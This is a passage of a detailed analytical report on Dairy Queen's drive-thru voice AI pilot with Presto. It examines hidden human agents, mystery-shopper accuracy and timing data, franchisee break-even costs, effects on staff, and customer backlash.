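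A podcast description from July 2025 is more suggestive, but still weak, evidence that agents were still helping in 2025. Lead With AI's *The AI That's Already Taking Your Drive-Thru Order* (2025) summarizes Gupta's "neuro-symbolic" approach as a combination of large language models and "human oversight" that prevents mistakes such as a burger with only onions. That wording may be the producer's, and Presto's own blog post two months later explains the approach as conversational AI with a built-in "playbook" for the drive-thru, without mentioning people.

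Presto's product page is the best evidence that the company still offers agents. The undated page, which was online in May 2026, lists four ways of running the system:

- **Agent-led:** remote agents lead the order and enter it.
- **Supervised AI:** the software leads, and agents watch constantly.
- **Unsupervised AI:** the software leads, and agents join if there is a problem.
- **Pure AI:** the software leads without any agents.

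An agent can therefore take part in three of the four, including the one called "unsupervised". The page also lists non-intervention rates and automation rates separately, which is clearer than the old company's practice of treating them as one measure. In March 2026, Presto's home page gave a non-intervention rate of "up to 95%". If the definition hasn't changed, that figure still leaves out agents, and "up to" means it is the best result, not the average.

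Any of the four arrangements could be in use at Dairy Queen. The chain could also use different ones in different restaurants, or start with agents for the first few weeks and then remove them. In The Verge's story on the expansion, Roth raised the possibility of workers abroad, but relied on Bloomberg's 2023 report and had no new information about Dairy Queen.

Presto's claim that about 90% of orders are correct also doesn't show how much of the order-taking people still do, because an order can be correct whether an agent or the software entered it.

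Agents entered 70% of orders with one version of the software at a few restaurants in the second half of 2023, but that share may not hold today. Presto has since introduced a version without agents, and language models have become much better at this kind of task. Still, the share may not be zero, given what the product page offers. Restaurant staff very likely take over some orders at Dairy Queen, since even Pure AI depends on such handoffs.

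Presto could show how much of the order-taking people still do by giving two figures from the pilot: the share of orders that off-site agents entered or corrected, and the share that restaurant staff took over. A franchisee could reasonably ask for both before signing a contract.

### The case for human backup, and against hiding it

An agent following the conversation can catch mistakes that the software misses, such as a third Blizzard that the driver never wanted, and could fix the order before the kitchen starts on it. Presto made a similar argument in its reply to the Bloomberg story, calling human help a deliberate choice that made its service more accurate and adaptable.

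Corrections can also help train the software, because each one pairs what a driver said with the correct order. Lefevre complained in 2024 that agents interrupted before the software had tried, which is an objection more to their timing than to their involvement. An agent who let the software finish before correcting it would provide both the mistake and the right answer, though the customer might wait a little longer.

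None of these benefits depends on keeping the agents secret. Presto told Bloomberg that restaurant operators care about efficient restaurants, "not whether their voice AI partner does or doesn't use humans". This is probably true on an ordinary day, when the owner mainly wants the crew left alone, but it is less convincing when the owner is choosing a supplier. Presto linked its profit on each restaurant to using fewer agents in its prospectus, so owners had reason to wonder whether the price would rise or the supplier would run out of money.

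In *How robot drive-thrus scare and exploit fast food workers* (2024), the sociologist Antonio Casilli argues that fast-food chains used the threat of replacement by AI against California workers campaigning for better pay. Meanwhile, he says, Presto's supposed automation relied heavily on outsourced workers in Asia. Employees who believed the 95% claim would have overestimated what the software could do and how well their employers could manage without them.

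However, accurate figures might not have reassured workers much, because a cashier loses the same work whether it goes to software or to someone in the Philippines. Disclosure would at least have let them argue about the right problem, which in 2023 was mostly the movement of their work abroad.

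## How accurate and how fast is it?

The only accuracy figure for Dairy Queen's voice AI comes from Presto, which says about 90% of orders were correct. Neither company has published service times. There is better evidence from other chains. In the summer of 2026, mystery shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's drive-thrus where voice AI was reportedly in use. They received the right food about as often as drive-thru customers in general, and their visits took about as long as other visits to the same three chains. But 120 visits are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

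### Dairy Queen's own figures

Presto gave its 90% figure without saying how many orders it covers or how employees at the same restaurants scored.

An accuracy of 90% is close to what customers get elsewhere. Across 13 large chains, 89.3% of drive-thru orders were correct in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *Intouch Insight Releases Annual Drive-Thru Study For 2026* (2026). But without a score for Dairy Queen's own employees, it is hard to tell whether 90% is good. Presto's software was an improvement if employees were getting 85% of orders right, but a step back if they were getting 95% right.

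It is also unclear what Presto counted. The wording suggests whole orders, but voice AI suppliers have used similar percentages for other things, including orders finished without a handoff. The choice makes a large difference, as an example with 100 orders of four items each shows:

| What "90%" might count | Four-item orders entirely right, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Single items the software enters correctly | About 66 in the till |
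| Whole orders the software enters correctly | 90 in the till, probably fewer at the window |
| Whole orders the customer receives correctly | 90 at the window |
| Orders finished without a handoff | Unknown |

If the software has a 90% chance of getting each item right, its chance of getting a four-item order entirely right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 97% per item, that chance rises to about 89%, which still leaves a mistake in roughly one order in nine. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, they probably cluster in noisy cars, so somewhat more orders would be entirely right.

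The kitchen crew also makes mistakes. If the software enters 90% of orders correctly and the crew fills 95% of those correctly, about 86% of customers get what they asked for.

Dairy Queen tested the system on Free Cone Day, a giveaway where simple orders could have raised the accuracy score a good deal. The same software that gets 89% of four-item orders right would get 97% of single-cone orders right. Kevin Baartman, Dairy Queen's head of information technology at the time, gave no accuracy figure for the day and no times to compare with an earlier giveaway when employees took the orders.

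Dairy Queen also reported a double-digit improvement in customer satisfaction, which is even harder to interpret. "Double-digit" could refer to percent or percentage points. For example, a rise from 60% to 66% of customers satisfied is a 10% improvement but only 6 percentage points. If Dairy Queen asked only 50 customers before the test and 50 during it, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The test also covered very few restaurants, so a new manager at one of them might have changed the score.

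### How Intouch Insight measures voice AI

Intouch Insight has published the most detailed outside measurements of voice AI at drive-thrus, some of them with the trade publication QSR Magazine. Intouch sells mystery shopping to restaurant chains, so it benefits when chains want their voice AI measured, but it doesn't appear to sell voice AI. None of the Intouch studies described here included Dairy Queen.

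For Intouch Insight's *2025 Annual Emerging Experiences* (2025), shoppers made 40 visits to each of Taco Bell, Wendy's and the chicken chain Bojangles, at lunch or dinner in January 2025. Each shopper ordered a main item, a side and a drink, and asked for a change to the order, which made the test harder than one with only plain orders.

In June and July 2025, shoppers for Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) made 165 ordinary visits to each of 13 chains, plus 40 visits to voice AI locations at each of three chains. Intouch repeated this design in June and July 2026, according to the web page for its *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026).

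The shoppers judge the food they receive, including the main item, side, drink and any special requests. If the voice AI enters "no gravy" correctly and the kitchen adds gravy anyway, the order counts as wrong. The scores therefore depend on the restaurant's staff as well as the software.

| When | Visits | Orders correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Shoppers who believed they had met voice AI | 95% | 89% across the 2024 study |
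| January 2025 | 120 at Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's | 83% | 89% across the 2024 study |
| June–July 2025 | 120 at three chains | 82.5% | 87% across 13 chains |
| June–July 2026 | 120 at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's | 90.8% | 89.3% across 13 chains |

The 95% comes from an article in which Intouch Insight wrote that accuracy "soared" with voice AI. A few months later, the company measured 83%. The software is unlikely to have worsened that much so quickly. Small samples and a different mix of restaurants probably explain much of the drop and could explain part of the later rise.

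### The rise from 82.5% to 90.8%

Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* found that voice AI is getting better at taking orders. Its accuracy rates correspond to 99 correct orders out of 120 in 2025 and 109 out of 120 in 2026, a difference of ten orders.

With samples of this size, the true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 75% to 88% in 2025 and from 84% to 95% in 2026. If accuracy hadn't changed between the two summers, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. That threshold is only a convention, and some improvement is quite likely given how fast speech and language models have been improving. But the improvement could be anything from zero to about 17 percentage points.

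Voice AI may not have caused all of the rise. Accuracy across the 13 chains in the main study rose by 2.4 points over the same year, perhaps because kitchens made fewer mistakes or the shoppers' orders were easier to fill.

Another problem is that the 90.8% accuracy figure seems to include 28 visits on which the AI took no part of the order. Intouch's web page describes all 120 visits as orders "where an AI assistant replaced the crew member", but its results show that the AI took some or all of the order on only 92 of them. Getting 109 orders right out of 120 would give 90.8%, while no whole number of orders out of 92 rounds to that figure (83 would be 90.2% and 84 would be 91.3%).

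Leaving those visits out probably wouldn't change the result much. Eleven of the 120 orders were wrong. If employees made mistakes at the main study's average rate, they made about three of the eleven, and about 91% of the orders involving AI were correct. Even if all eleven mistakes happened on orders involving AI, 88% of those orders were correct.

The chains may also have changed between the two summers. The text of the 2025 report doesn't name the three where shoppers tried voice AI. If one of them was Bojangles, as in the January study, replacing it with Burger King might by itself have added one or two points to the three-chain average. Chicken chains had the lowest accuracy in the main 2025 study, at 83%, while Burger King scored 88%.

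### Why voice AI looked faster in 2025

Until 2026, Intouch's studies found that voice AI saved time. An infographic from Intouch Insight (2024) put the saving at 29 seconds. In the January 2025 study, visits to voice AI locations averaged 5 minutes 17 seconds, against a benchmark of 5:29, and Intouch Insight's (2025) press release presented the 12-second gap as a sign of faster service. That summer, service time, which runs from the start of the order until the customer drives off with the food, was 3:53 at voice AI locations and 4:15 in the main study. In 2026 the advantage disappeared, with a total time of 5:14 at AI locations and 5:15 at the same chains in the main study.

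Most of the change comes from comparing times at the same chains. The earlier studies compared a few chains using voice AI with an average that included much slower ones, such as Chick-fil-A, where a visit took 7 minutes and 6 seconds in 2025. Taco Bell is one of the fastest chains whether a person or AI takes the order, so it could beat that average even if voice AI slowed it down.

The old comparison would have shown a time saving in 2026 too. Voice AI locations, at 5:14, would have looked 10 seconds faster than the 5:24 average across all 13 chains. But the three chains where shoppers tried voice AI average 5:15, based on the times Daily Voice lists for Taco Bell (4:52), Wendy's (5:04) and Burger King (5:49).

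The newer comparison would also shrink the AI's lead in the summer of 2025, from 22 seconds to 4, if shoppers tried voice AI at the same three chains that year. Ordinary service times at those chains averaged 3:57.

Taco Bell's results from January 2025 show how misleading the general average could be. Its voice AI locations took 5:15, which was 14 seconds faster than the benchmark. But Intouch Insight reports that Taco Bell's own average in the 2024 study was 4:15, so the AI locations were a minute slower than the chain's 2024 average. This doesn't prove the AI caused the delay, because the January shoppers came only at lunch and dinner, all asked for a change to their order, and found more cars in line than the benchmark average.

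Wendy's made a closer comparison in its first test, in Columbus, Ohio. Fortune reported that service at the AI drive-thru was 22 seconds faster than the regional average. But the restaurant Wendy's picked for the trial may have been better run than its neighbors.

All of these gaps are small compared with how much drive-thru visits vary. In the main 2026 study, half of the visits took less than 4:25, while the slowest tenth took at least 9:56. Times vary so much that comparing the 120 voice AI visits with the 495 ordinary visits to the same three chains leaves a margin of error of roughly 45 seconds either way. The 2026 result is good evidence against a saving of more than about a minute per order, but it can't show whether voice AI saves 20 seconds, adds 20 seconds or makes no difference.

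Voice AI was never very likely to save much time, because it handles only part of the visit. In 2025, the average customer spent 1 minute 20 seconds waiting to reach the speaker and 1 minute 47 seconds at the pickup window. That left about two and a half minutes for ordering, driving forward and paying, and even a perfect order-taker can shorten only some of that. Voice AI could also speed up service at the window by freeing an employee to help there, but the timings don't show this effect separately.

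### How often employees step in

Intouch's counts of handoffs don't depend on suppliers' definitions, but they leave out any silent corrections by off-site agents. In January 2025, the AI finished 89 of the 120 orders without help that the shopper noticed, and an employee stepped in on 26, or 22%. Intouch doesn't explain the other five. About 42% of the shoppers who were handed off blamed an AI glitch. One said the software had added five salads before a person confirmed that the shopper wanted only one of each item.

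The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* gives handoff rates of 3% at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. With 40 visits per chain, that is 1, 12 and 13 handoffs, which add up to Intouch's total of 26.

| January 2025 | Employee stepped in | Orders correct | "Easy and smooth" | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% | 67% | 5:30 |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% | 57% | 5:15 |
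| Wendy's | 33% | 80% | 23% | 5:06 |

The gap between Bojangles and the other two is so large that it is unlikely to be chance, even with so few visits. The Next Web attributes it to the maturity of Hi Auto, which supplies the Bojangles system. Its article reads like promotion for Hi Auto. It praises the company's scale and mentions a supplier award from Bojangles, but leaves out that Bojangles had the lowest accuracy of the three. The text has no byline or sponsorship label, so it isn't clear whether anyone paid for it.

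The article also credits the Bojangles system with cutting wait time by 40 seconds. Intouch defines wait time as the time before the customer starts to order, which depends mostly on how many cars are ahead. Total time at Bojangles was one second longer than the benchmark.

The low handoff rate at Bojangles could also mean that the software kept taking orders it should have handed off. The chain's 78% accuracy is weak evidence for that explanation. KFC scored 79% and Popeyes 81% in the main study that summer, so Bojangles may have had the usual error rate for a chicken chain. Off-site agents may also have kept the handoff rate low, since Hi Auto's service includes human oversight.

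The summer 2025 study suggests that handoffs help customers get the right food. The AI took the whole order on 72% of visits, and 81% of those orders were correct. On another 21%, the AI began the order and an employee took over, and 95% of those orders were correct. (On the remaining 7%, the AI only greeted the customer.) Employees did better even though they probably received the harder orders, since the usual reasons for a handoff were a customization, a question or an unavailable item. But there were only about 25 handoffs, so the difference could be due to chance.

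In 2026, the AI took part in 92 orders and finished 77 of them alone. Whether that is better or worse than before depends on which visits are included:

| Study | Finished by AI, share of all visits | Finished by AI, share of the orders it began |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 74% | 77% |
| June–July 2025 | 72% | 77% |
| June–July 2026 | 64% | 84% |

The share among all visits fell because the AI took no part in 28 orders in 2026. Employees may have switched it off or answered first, or the reports that those restaurants used it may have been wrong. The share among the orders the AI began is the fairer measure of the software. It rose by 7 points, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples this small.

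According to PYMNTS, QSR Magazine's 2026 Drive-Thru Report found that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee's help at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, twice the previous year's rate. The chains are the same and QSR Magazine has worked with Intouch before, so the figure probably comes from the same visits. But it doesn't match the 77 completed orders, which are 64% of 120 or 84% of 92.

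The claim about the previous year doesn't fit either, because half of 40% is 20% and Intouch reported that AI took the whole order on 72% of visits in 2025. The 20% is close to the 21% of orders that employees took over that year, so someone may have confused orders that needed an employee's help with orders that didn't. That still wouldn't explain the 40%, because employees took over only 15 of the 92 orders in 2026, or 16%. QSR Magazine may have used a stricter definition, for example by excluding orders that a customer had to repeat. Intouch's figures are safer to use because it gives the number of visits behind them.

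### Repeating the order, ease and satisfaction

In 2026, shoppers using voice AI drive-thrus rated the speaker clear on 97.4% of visits, but nearly three in ten still had to repeat part of their order. That share was 25% in January 2025 and 34% that summer, when the main study's average was 22%. These figures show no clear improvement.

In the main 2025 study, customers who didn't have to repeat any of their order finished 1 minute 25 seconds sooner on average than those who did. Repetition probably causes only part of that difference, because long, complicated orders take more time and are also more likely to need repeating.

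About 63% of shoppers in 2026 described the interaction with the AI as easy, and 21.7% found it difficult. These percentages match 58 and 20 of the 92 shoppers whose orders the AI took or began, so they seem to exclude visits without AI.

Overall satisfaction was still 94.2% (which matches 113 of all 120 visits), against 93.8% in the main study. But satisfaction covers the whole visit, including the food and the employee at the window. Mystery shoppers are also paid to order, whereas a real customer who dislikes talking to a machine may drive off or stop coming, and wouldn't appear in the score.

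In the summer of 2025, satisfaction was 97% at voice AI locations and 91% in the main study, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Intouch Insight suggested that novelty partly explained the gap. If so, the effect should fade as customers get used to voice AI. The drop to 94.2% fits that explanation, but the drop amounts to about three visits. The January 2025 study found no advantage for voice AI, with 93% satisfied at voice AI locations and 94% in the benchmark.

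Voice AI and employees differed most clearly in upselling in 2026. Shoppers heard a suggestion on 79.2% of visits to AI locations, 20 points more than at the same chains in the main study. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Applying these results to Dairy Queen

At least three of the four chains in these studies use a different supplier from Dairy Queen, which uses Presto. Bojangles uses Hi Auto, Taco Bell works with Omilia, and Wendy's developed its system with Google. Their results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of how well Presto's software performs.

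The menus differ as well. Customization caused 62% of the incorrect AI orders in the summer of 2025, and it was also the most common cause of mistakes across the main 2026 study, at 43%. One shopper in 2026 wanted chili as the side of a combo meal, but the AI apparently defaulted to fries, and the shopper received and paid for an extra side. A similar mistake could happen with a Dairy Queen chicken strip basket, and an extra topping on a Blizzard is another change the software has to record. Presto's accuracy at Dairy Queen therefore depends heavily on what customers in the pilot ordered.

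Dairy Queen could compare its software's accuracy with its employees' with fairly little work. To distinguish reliably between 90% and 87% accuracy, it would need to check roughly 1,800 orders taken by the AI and 1,800 taken by employees. If 40 restaurants took part, each would check 45 of each kind. They would need to compare the food in the bag with a recording of what the customer said, because checking it against the kitchen ticket would miss any order the software had misheard.

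## What do restaurant owners gain, and what happens to staff?

Voice AI can benefit a restaurant owner by selling more to each customer and by reducing the hours of work the owner pays for. At a typical Dairy Queen, the reduced hours probably matter more. If Presto still charges about what its 2023 investor slides imply, an owner with modest upselling gains would have to cut two to three paid hours a day to break even. Taco Bell's parent company says voice AI makes workers stay in their jobs longer, but it hasn't published the numbers.

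### Who decides and who pays

In a franchised chain, head office usually chooses the supplier, and each franchisee then decides whether to buy. Presto's *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2023) says the old Presto company sold its software this way, signing a contract with the brand's owner before approaching franchisees. Presto warned investors that the first contract didn't guarantee that any franchisee would sign up. At CKE, which owns Carl's Jr. and Hardee's, franchisees had about 2,532 restaurants and CKE itself had only 243.

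Presto's pilots typically lasted three to 12 months, and the contracts that followed ran for 12 to 36 months, at prices set for each customer. On that timetable, a Dairy Queen pilot that began in April 2026 would end between July 2026 and April 2027, so some franchisees may not have had to decide yet whether to sign a contract. Neither company has published the terms for Dairy Queen.

A chain can also buy the software and charge its franchisees a technology fee to recover the cost. In a guide for prospective franchisees, the burger chain Jack in the Box writes that almost every fast-food brand now charges such a fee, and that some of the fees cover drive-thru AI. Wendy's charges each restaurant $6,620 to $15,000 a year for technology in general, according to Franchise Direct. If Dairy Queen did the same, its franchisees might have to pay for voice AI whether or not it saved them money.

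Dairy Queen and its franchisees don't gain equally from the software. 1851 Franchise lists the chain's 2026 fees as 4% of gross sales at a Grill & Chill and 5% at a Treats store, plus 5% to 6% for sales promotion. If voice AI brings a Grill & Chill an extra $100 in sales, Dairy Queen collects $4 in license fees, even if the owner makes no profit on the sale, but it gets nothing if the owner saves $100 in wages. Dairy Queen therefore has more reason to care about upselling than about reducing franchisees' staff hours.

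Presto earns its fee either way, at least until the contract ends. *Next Generation Enterprise Grade AI and Automation Solutions for the Restaurant Industry* (2023), a set of Presto investor slides, shows that the company also planned to keep more of the fee by cutting off-site agents' hours. Cutting those hours helps a franchisee only if the software has improved enough to handle orders without the agents. Otherwise the crew has to take over more orders, and the owner loses some of the time the software was supposed to save.

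An owner can also lose money on a system that suits other companies better. Chaac Pizza Northeast, a Pizza Hut franchisee, has sued over losses it blames on an AI delivery system. According to Moneywise, Chaac claims the system showed DoorDash drivers when orders would be ready, so they delayed pickups to combine deliveries while pizzas sat. These are only allegations, and they don't involve drive-thrus, but a Dairy Queen owner would have a similar problem if voice AI raised sales slightly while driving away regular customers.

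### What the software costs

Presto doesn't advertise a price, but its March 2023 investor slides imply one of about $1,440 a month per drive-thru. Presto estimated that its market was worth $2.25 billion a year by multiplying 130,000 drive-thrus by its fees for voice AI. Two other estimates in the same slides imply monthly prices of about $1,075 and $1,590.

These fees are more than three years old, and Presto had a reason to make its market look large. The price may well be lower now, since language models have become much cheaper and Presto offers a version without agents. A large franchisee could probably also negotiate a discount.

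At these fees, Presto would collect between $39 million and $57 million a year if all 3,000 Dairy Queen drive-thrus used its system. That helps explain why Presto talks about the whole chain while Dairy Queen talks about "select" franchisees.

### A break-even example

The example below is a rough calculation for one restaurant, and most of its numbers are assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
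|---|---|---|
| Drive-thru orders | 200 a day | Assumed |
| Orders with an upsell offer | Up from 59% to 79% | The gap mystery shoppers found at other chains in 2026 |
| Extra offers that customers accept | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
| Price of the extra item | $2 | Assumed |
| Paid work saved | 1 hour a day at $15 | Assumed |
| Share of extra sales the owner keeps | 60% | Assumes 30% for ingredients and packaging, 10% for franchise fees |

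The software makes 40 more offers a day than employees would. Customers accept four of them, which adds $8 a day, or $240 in a 30-day month. The owner keeps about $144 of that. Saving one hour of work a day is worth another $450 a month, for a total of $594. With a monthly fee between $1,075 and $1,590, the owner loses roughly $480 to $1,000 a month.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

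| Change | Owner's monthly gain before the fee |
|---|---|
| None | $594 |
| No hours saved | $144 |
| 300 orders a day | $666 |
| Extra items cost $4 | $738 |
| Customers accept 35% of the extra offers | $954 |
| 3 hours saved a day | $1,494 |

The owner's gain depends most on how many hours of work the system saves. The owner breaks even at about two hours a day with the lowest fee and a little over three with the highest. Higher wages reduce the hours needed. Hi Auto's *Sales Per Labor Hour* (2026) puts the full cost of a California worker on the $20 minimum wage at $25 an hour, and at that rate the owner breaks even at about one to two hours a day.

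Extra sales also depend on how often customers accept upsells. In 2023, Presto reported an acceptance rate of nearly 35%, which would raise the extra sales in the example from $240 to $840 a month. That rate may overstate the gain, because some customers who say yes to a drink would have ordered one anyway.

Other supplier claims are much more optimistic. *Robots Work the Drive-Thru*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story, reports Presto's older claims of $3,000 in savings and $4,500 in additional revenue per store each month. For a restaurant with 200 orders a day, $4,500 is 75 cents per order. At Presto's own rates, with offers on 80% of orders and 35% of them accepted, revenue would rise that much only if the average extra item cost about $2.70 and employees would have sold none of them. Employees would probably have sold some, since mystery shoppers heard them make an offer on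 about 59% of visits.

Omilia, which supplies Taco Bell, claims even more. Its chief product officer wrote in QSR Web's *Voice AI has rewritten the drive-thru, the future of QSR* (2026) that the average check at Taco Bell had risen by 5% to 10%. If the average order in the example costs $10, that would bring the owner $1,800 to $3,600 a month and pay for the software without saving any hours. But Ryan Weaver, the chief executive of Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken, puts his chain's sales increase at only 1% to 2%, which would bring the owner in the example $360 to $720 a month, less than the fee.

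Weaver's estimate is easier to believe than Omilia's, because Omilia is selling the product and Weaver presents the extra sales as a bonus on top of the labor savings. But his estimate appears in his supplier's marketing, and neither company explains how it separated the effect of voice AI from that of price increases or new menu items.

The restaurant's size matters too. Franzy, a franchise listing site, puts average Grill & Chill revenue at about $1 million a year, based on the chain's 2024 disclosure document. At $10 an order, that is roughly 270 orders a day, including counter orders. An average Grill & Chill could have 200 drive-thru orders a day, but many Treats stores probably have fewer. Sales at an ice cream chain presumably also fall in winter, while a fixed monthly fee would stay the same.

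Fortune (2024) reported that Checkers & Rally's would not install voice AI at every restaurant, partly because some sell too little to justify the cost.

### From saved minutes to saved hours

Taking 200 orders at about a minute each requires 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. This is close to Hi Auto's estimate that order-taking uses three to five hours of work a day at a one-lane drive-thru and six to eight at a two-lane one. Not all of that time becomes savings, because 3 hours and 20 minutes spread over a 12-hour day is about 17 minutes an hour, which isn't enough for an owner to schedule one fewer employee.

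At a quiet Dairy Queen, the employee who takes drive-thru orders may also take payments and make Blizzards, so the restaurant still needs that person when software takes the orders. The owner saves wages mainly during a lunch or evening rush, if an employee would otherwise be scheduled only to take orders. Voice AI can also make it easier to manage without a replacement when somebody calls in sick.

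Presto's older estimate of the savings was higher. In its March 2023 slides, Presto promised savings equal to one full-time job, or nine hours a day. The nine hours came from a sponsored magazine article about Checkers & Rally's, where Presto was then reselling Hi Auto's technology, so the figure didn't reflect Presto's own software. It is also above the range Hi Auto gives today.

Hi Auto also counts the same time twice in its blog post. It values five saved hours a day at $3,000 a month in lower labor costs, then says the hours "don't disappear" because staff move to other tasks. An owner saves the $3,000 only by paying for five fewer hours of work a day. If everyone stays on the schedule, service may be faster and the food better, but labor costs stay the same.

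Some chains cut hours. Weaver says Lee's covers the cost of the software by cutting labor hours from its weekly budget. Richard Del Valle, an executive at Bojangles, says his chain reduces only "fringe hours", so employees don't feel they have lost anything. In Hi Auto's example, a restaurant goes from 60 hours of work a day to 55. That cut adds up to 35 hours a week, about one full-time job, though nobody has to be fired. If the restaurant spread it evenly over 20 employees, each would lose almost two hours a week, or about $26 at $15 an hour.

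Others doubt that chains can or should cut staff. The Restaurant Business column *AI is not coming to save your labor costs* argues that the technology should almost never take a person off the day's schedule, because fewer staff means worse service and eventually lower sales. A Food Institute opinion piece claims that fast-food chains aren't removing drive-thru employees at all, since they need someone to fix the software's mistakes. Lee's and Bojangles show that that claim is too broad. Still, a chain can keep an employee at every drive-thru and schedule fewer hours overall, so both accounts may be partly right.

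### Taco Bell's claim that workers quit less

On October 13, 2026, Erika Burkhardt, chief legal officer of Taco Bell's parent company, Yum! Brands, said at a Fortune conference that AI was "actually increasing retention among our team members". She said this was because it makes their jobs easier by removing the tense parts of taking orders. Burkhardt was defending the company's use of AI against public criticism, and *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes no figures from her.

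Yum executive Chris Turner had already said in 2025 that turnover had fallen at the 600 or so Taco Bell restaurants with voice AI (CX Dive). In July 2026, when the number passed 890, the companies said retention was higher at those restaurants than at other locations (CXM Today). PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) describes Omilia's version as "early signs" of lower turnover. Burkhardt spoke more confidently three months later but offered no new evidence.

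The explanation is plausible, because taking orders over a headset while handling money is stressful, and people leave stressful jobs. The July comparison with other locations also helps, because it accounts for changes in the job market that affected every Taco Bell. But it doesn't show that the restaurants were similar to begin with. If Taco Bell installed the software first at restaurants with better managers or higher pay, those restaurants would have kept more workers anyway.

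Lee's restaurants report 17% lower turnover with Hi Auto's system, according to promotional material on Restaurant Dive (2026). PYMNTS reports that 3.5% of hotel and restaurant workers quit in August, the highest rate of any US industry. At that monthly rate, a restaurant with 25 employees would lose ten or eleven a year, and a 17% reduction would mean about two fewer. This would save the owner some hiring and training, but one restaurant's count could easily change by two for other reasons.

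Taco Bell has far more data. If its 890 restaurants also have about 25 employees each, roughly 780 people would quit in a typical month, and a 17% drop would mean about 130 fewer, which would be easy to see. Taco Bell could make a convincing case by comparing the change in turnover at each restaurant after installation with turnover at restaurants that got the software later. Labor economists could use the same payroll records to check whether employees' hours fell, since a worker can stay in a job and still earn less.

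### The work that remains

Employees may still wear a headset when the software takes orders. Turner said he wore one for up to two hours at a Taco Bell and heard only one conversation that needed an employee. This could be much easier for a worker than taking every order, or it could mean listening to one customer's order while serving another customer at the window.

How much staff time voice AI saves depends largely on how often employees have to take over an order. In the summer of 2026, they took over about 16% of the orders that voice AI began at three large chains. At 200 orders a day, that would be 33 interruptions, or one every 22 minutes in a 12-hour day. If each takes a minute, the crew loses about half an hour of the time it saved. Cutting handoffs by half, as PYMNTS reported happened at Checkers & Rally's, would mean one interruption every 44 minutes.

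Hi Auto has published some encouraging accounts of how employees react, though mostly from their bosses. Jason Amell, who oversees 27 Checkers & Rally's restaurants for a franchisee, says his employees were grateful to stop taking orders. He also says new employees are easier to train because they no longer have to get over their fear of the microphone. But someone who has never taken orders may struggle when the software hands over a difficult one or stops working during a rush.

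The most direct account of work in the restaurant comes from Linda Ronda, a general manager at Checkers & Rally's. She says that running to the front to answer the speaker used to be stressful, and that the crew can now give customers at the window their full attention (Indie Hackers). But she is a manager quoted in a supplier's promotional article. An employee whose hours had been cut might describe the change differently, and such an article would be unlikely to quote that employee.

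Chains can also use AI to monitor employees. SmartBrief's *Voice AI finds its voice in the restaurant industry* describes Patty, an assistant in employees' headsets at 500 Burger King restaurants. It tracks whether they say words like "please" and "thank you" and gives managers feedback on their service. Patty is separate from the software that takes orders, and neither Dairy Queen nor Presto has announced anything similar. But this kind of monitoring would be easier to add to a system that already records the drive-thru, and some workers would probably find being monitored more stressful than taking orders.

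### What Dairy Queen and Presto have promised

Dairy Queen promises to free staff for "high-value tasks", while Presto promises lower labor costs. A restaurant can do both if the owner cuts one staff hour and uses another to make Blizzards faster, but the same hour can't serve both purposes. The old Presto company was more direct in its 2023 filing, telling investors that its products let restaurants operate with fewer staff.

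Neither company can promise Dairy Queen workers that they will keep their hours, because franchisees employ the staff and write the schedules at nearly all of the restaurants. One owner may use the software to improve service during the summer rush, while another with higher wages and thinner profits may cut a shift. The companies have not published the software's fee. They also have not published the hours worked before and after installation or the number of employees who quit, which the franchisees in the pilot will have in their payroll records.

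## What do customers object to, and what protects them?

The backlash that Fox News reported in April was mostly a reaction to the news itself, because very few people could have ordered from Dairy Queen's voice AI by then. Surveys are better evidence, and they show that most Americans would rather deal with a person, though far fewer say that AI in restaurants makes them uncomfortable. Customers have limited legal protection. Only a few US states require a business to tell customers when they are talking to a machine, and no court appears to have decided how wiretapping laws apply to a drive-thru order.

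### The backlash in April

McGreal's Fox News story came out five days after the announcement. CX Dive reported that the first phase of the rollout would take place over the next few weeks, so the software may still have been running only at the few test restaurants. Most people complaining online must have been reacting to the plan, or to AI they had used at another chain.

McGreal quotes only one of them, a Reddit user who hated "fast-food AI in general" and wrote that employees have to take over nine times out of ten. The quoted comment doesn't mention a visit to Dairy Queen. That rate is far higher than any that mystery shoppers found at other chains, where employees took over roughly one order in five on average. A single restaurant could still perform that badly, so the comment may accurately describe the writer's own experience.

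McGreal paraphrases the other critics as wanting a more direct and human experience, and describes the reactions as ranging from "frustration to cautious acceptance". That description is much milder than the headline's "backlash". The story doesn't include a count of the comments, so it isn't clear whether the critics were a majority.

Other sites then made the reaction sound worse. The Chef Recipe's *Dairy Queen Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI and Customers Are Furious* (2026) repeats the same Reddit comment and quotes no other customer. A reader who saw both headlines could easily have thought the anger was spreading.

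Kristen Charpentier, who ordered in Cary, North Carolina, appears to be the only named Dairy Queen customer to have described the software publicly since then. She liked it, and told WIRED that she would have wanted an AI coworker when she worked at a Dairy Queen drive-thru as a teenager. No franchisee in the pilot seems to have spoken publicly about customers' reactions.

### What the surveys asked

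Two reports from the summer of 2026 seem to conflict. *3 in 4 diners open to restaurant AI, PAR survey finds* (QSR Web, 2026) reported that the share of Americans uncomfortable with AI in restaurants had fallen from 41% in 2025 to 27%. A few weeks earlier, *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026) reported that about 80% of consumers preferred human order takers to AI agents. The 80% figure comes from Metrigy, an advisory firm, and other outlets repeated it in August.

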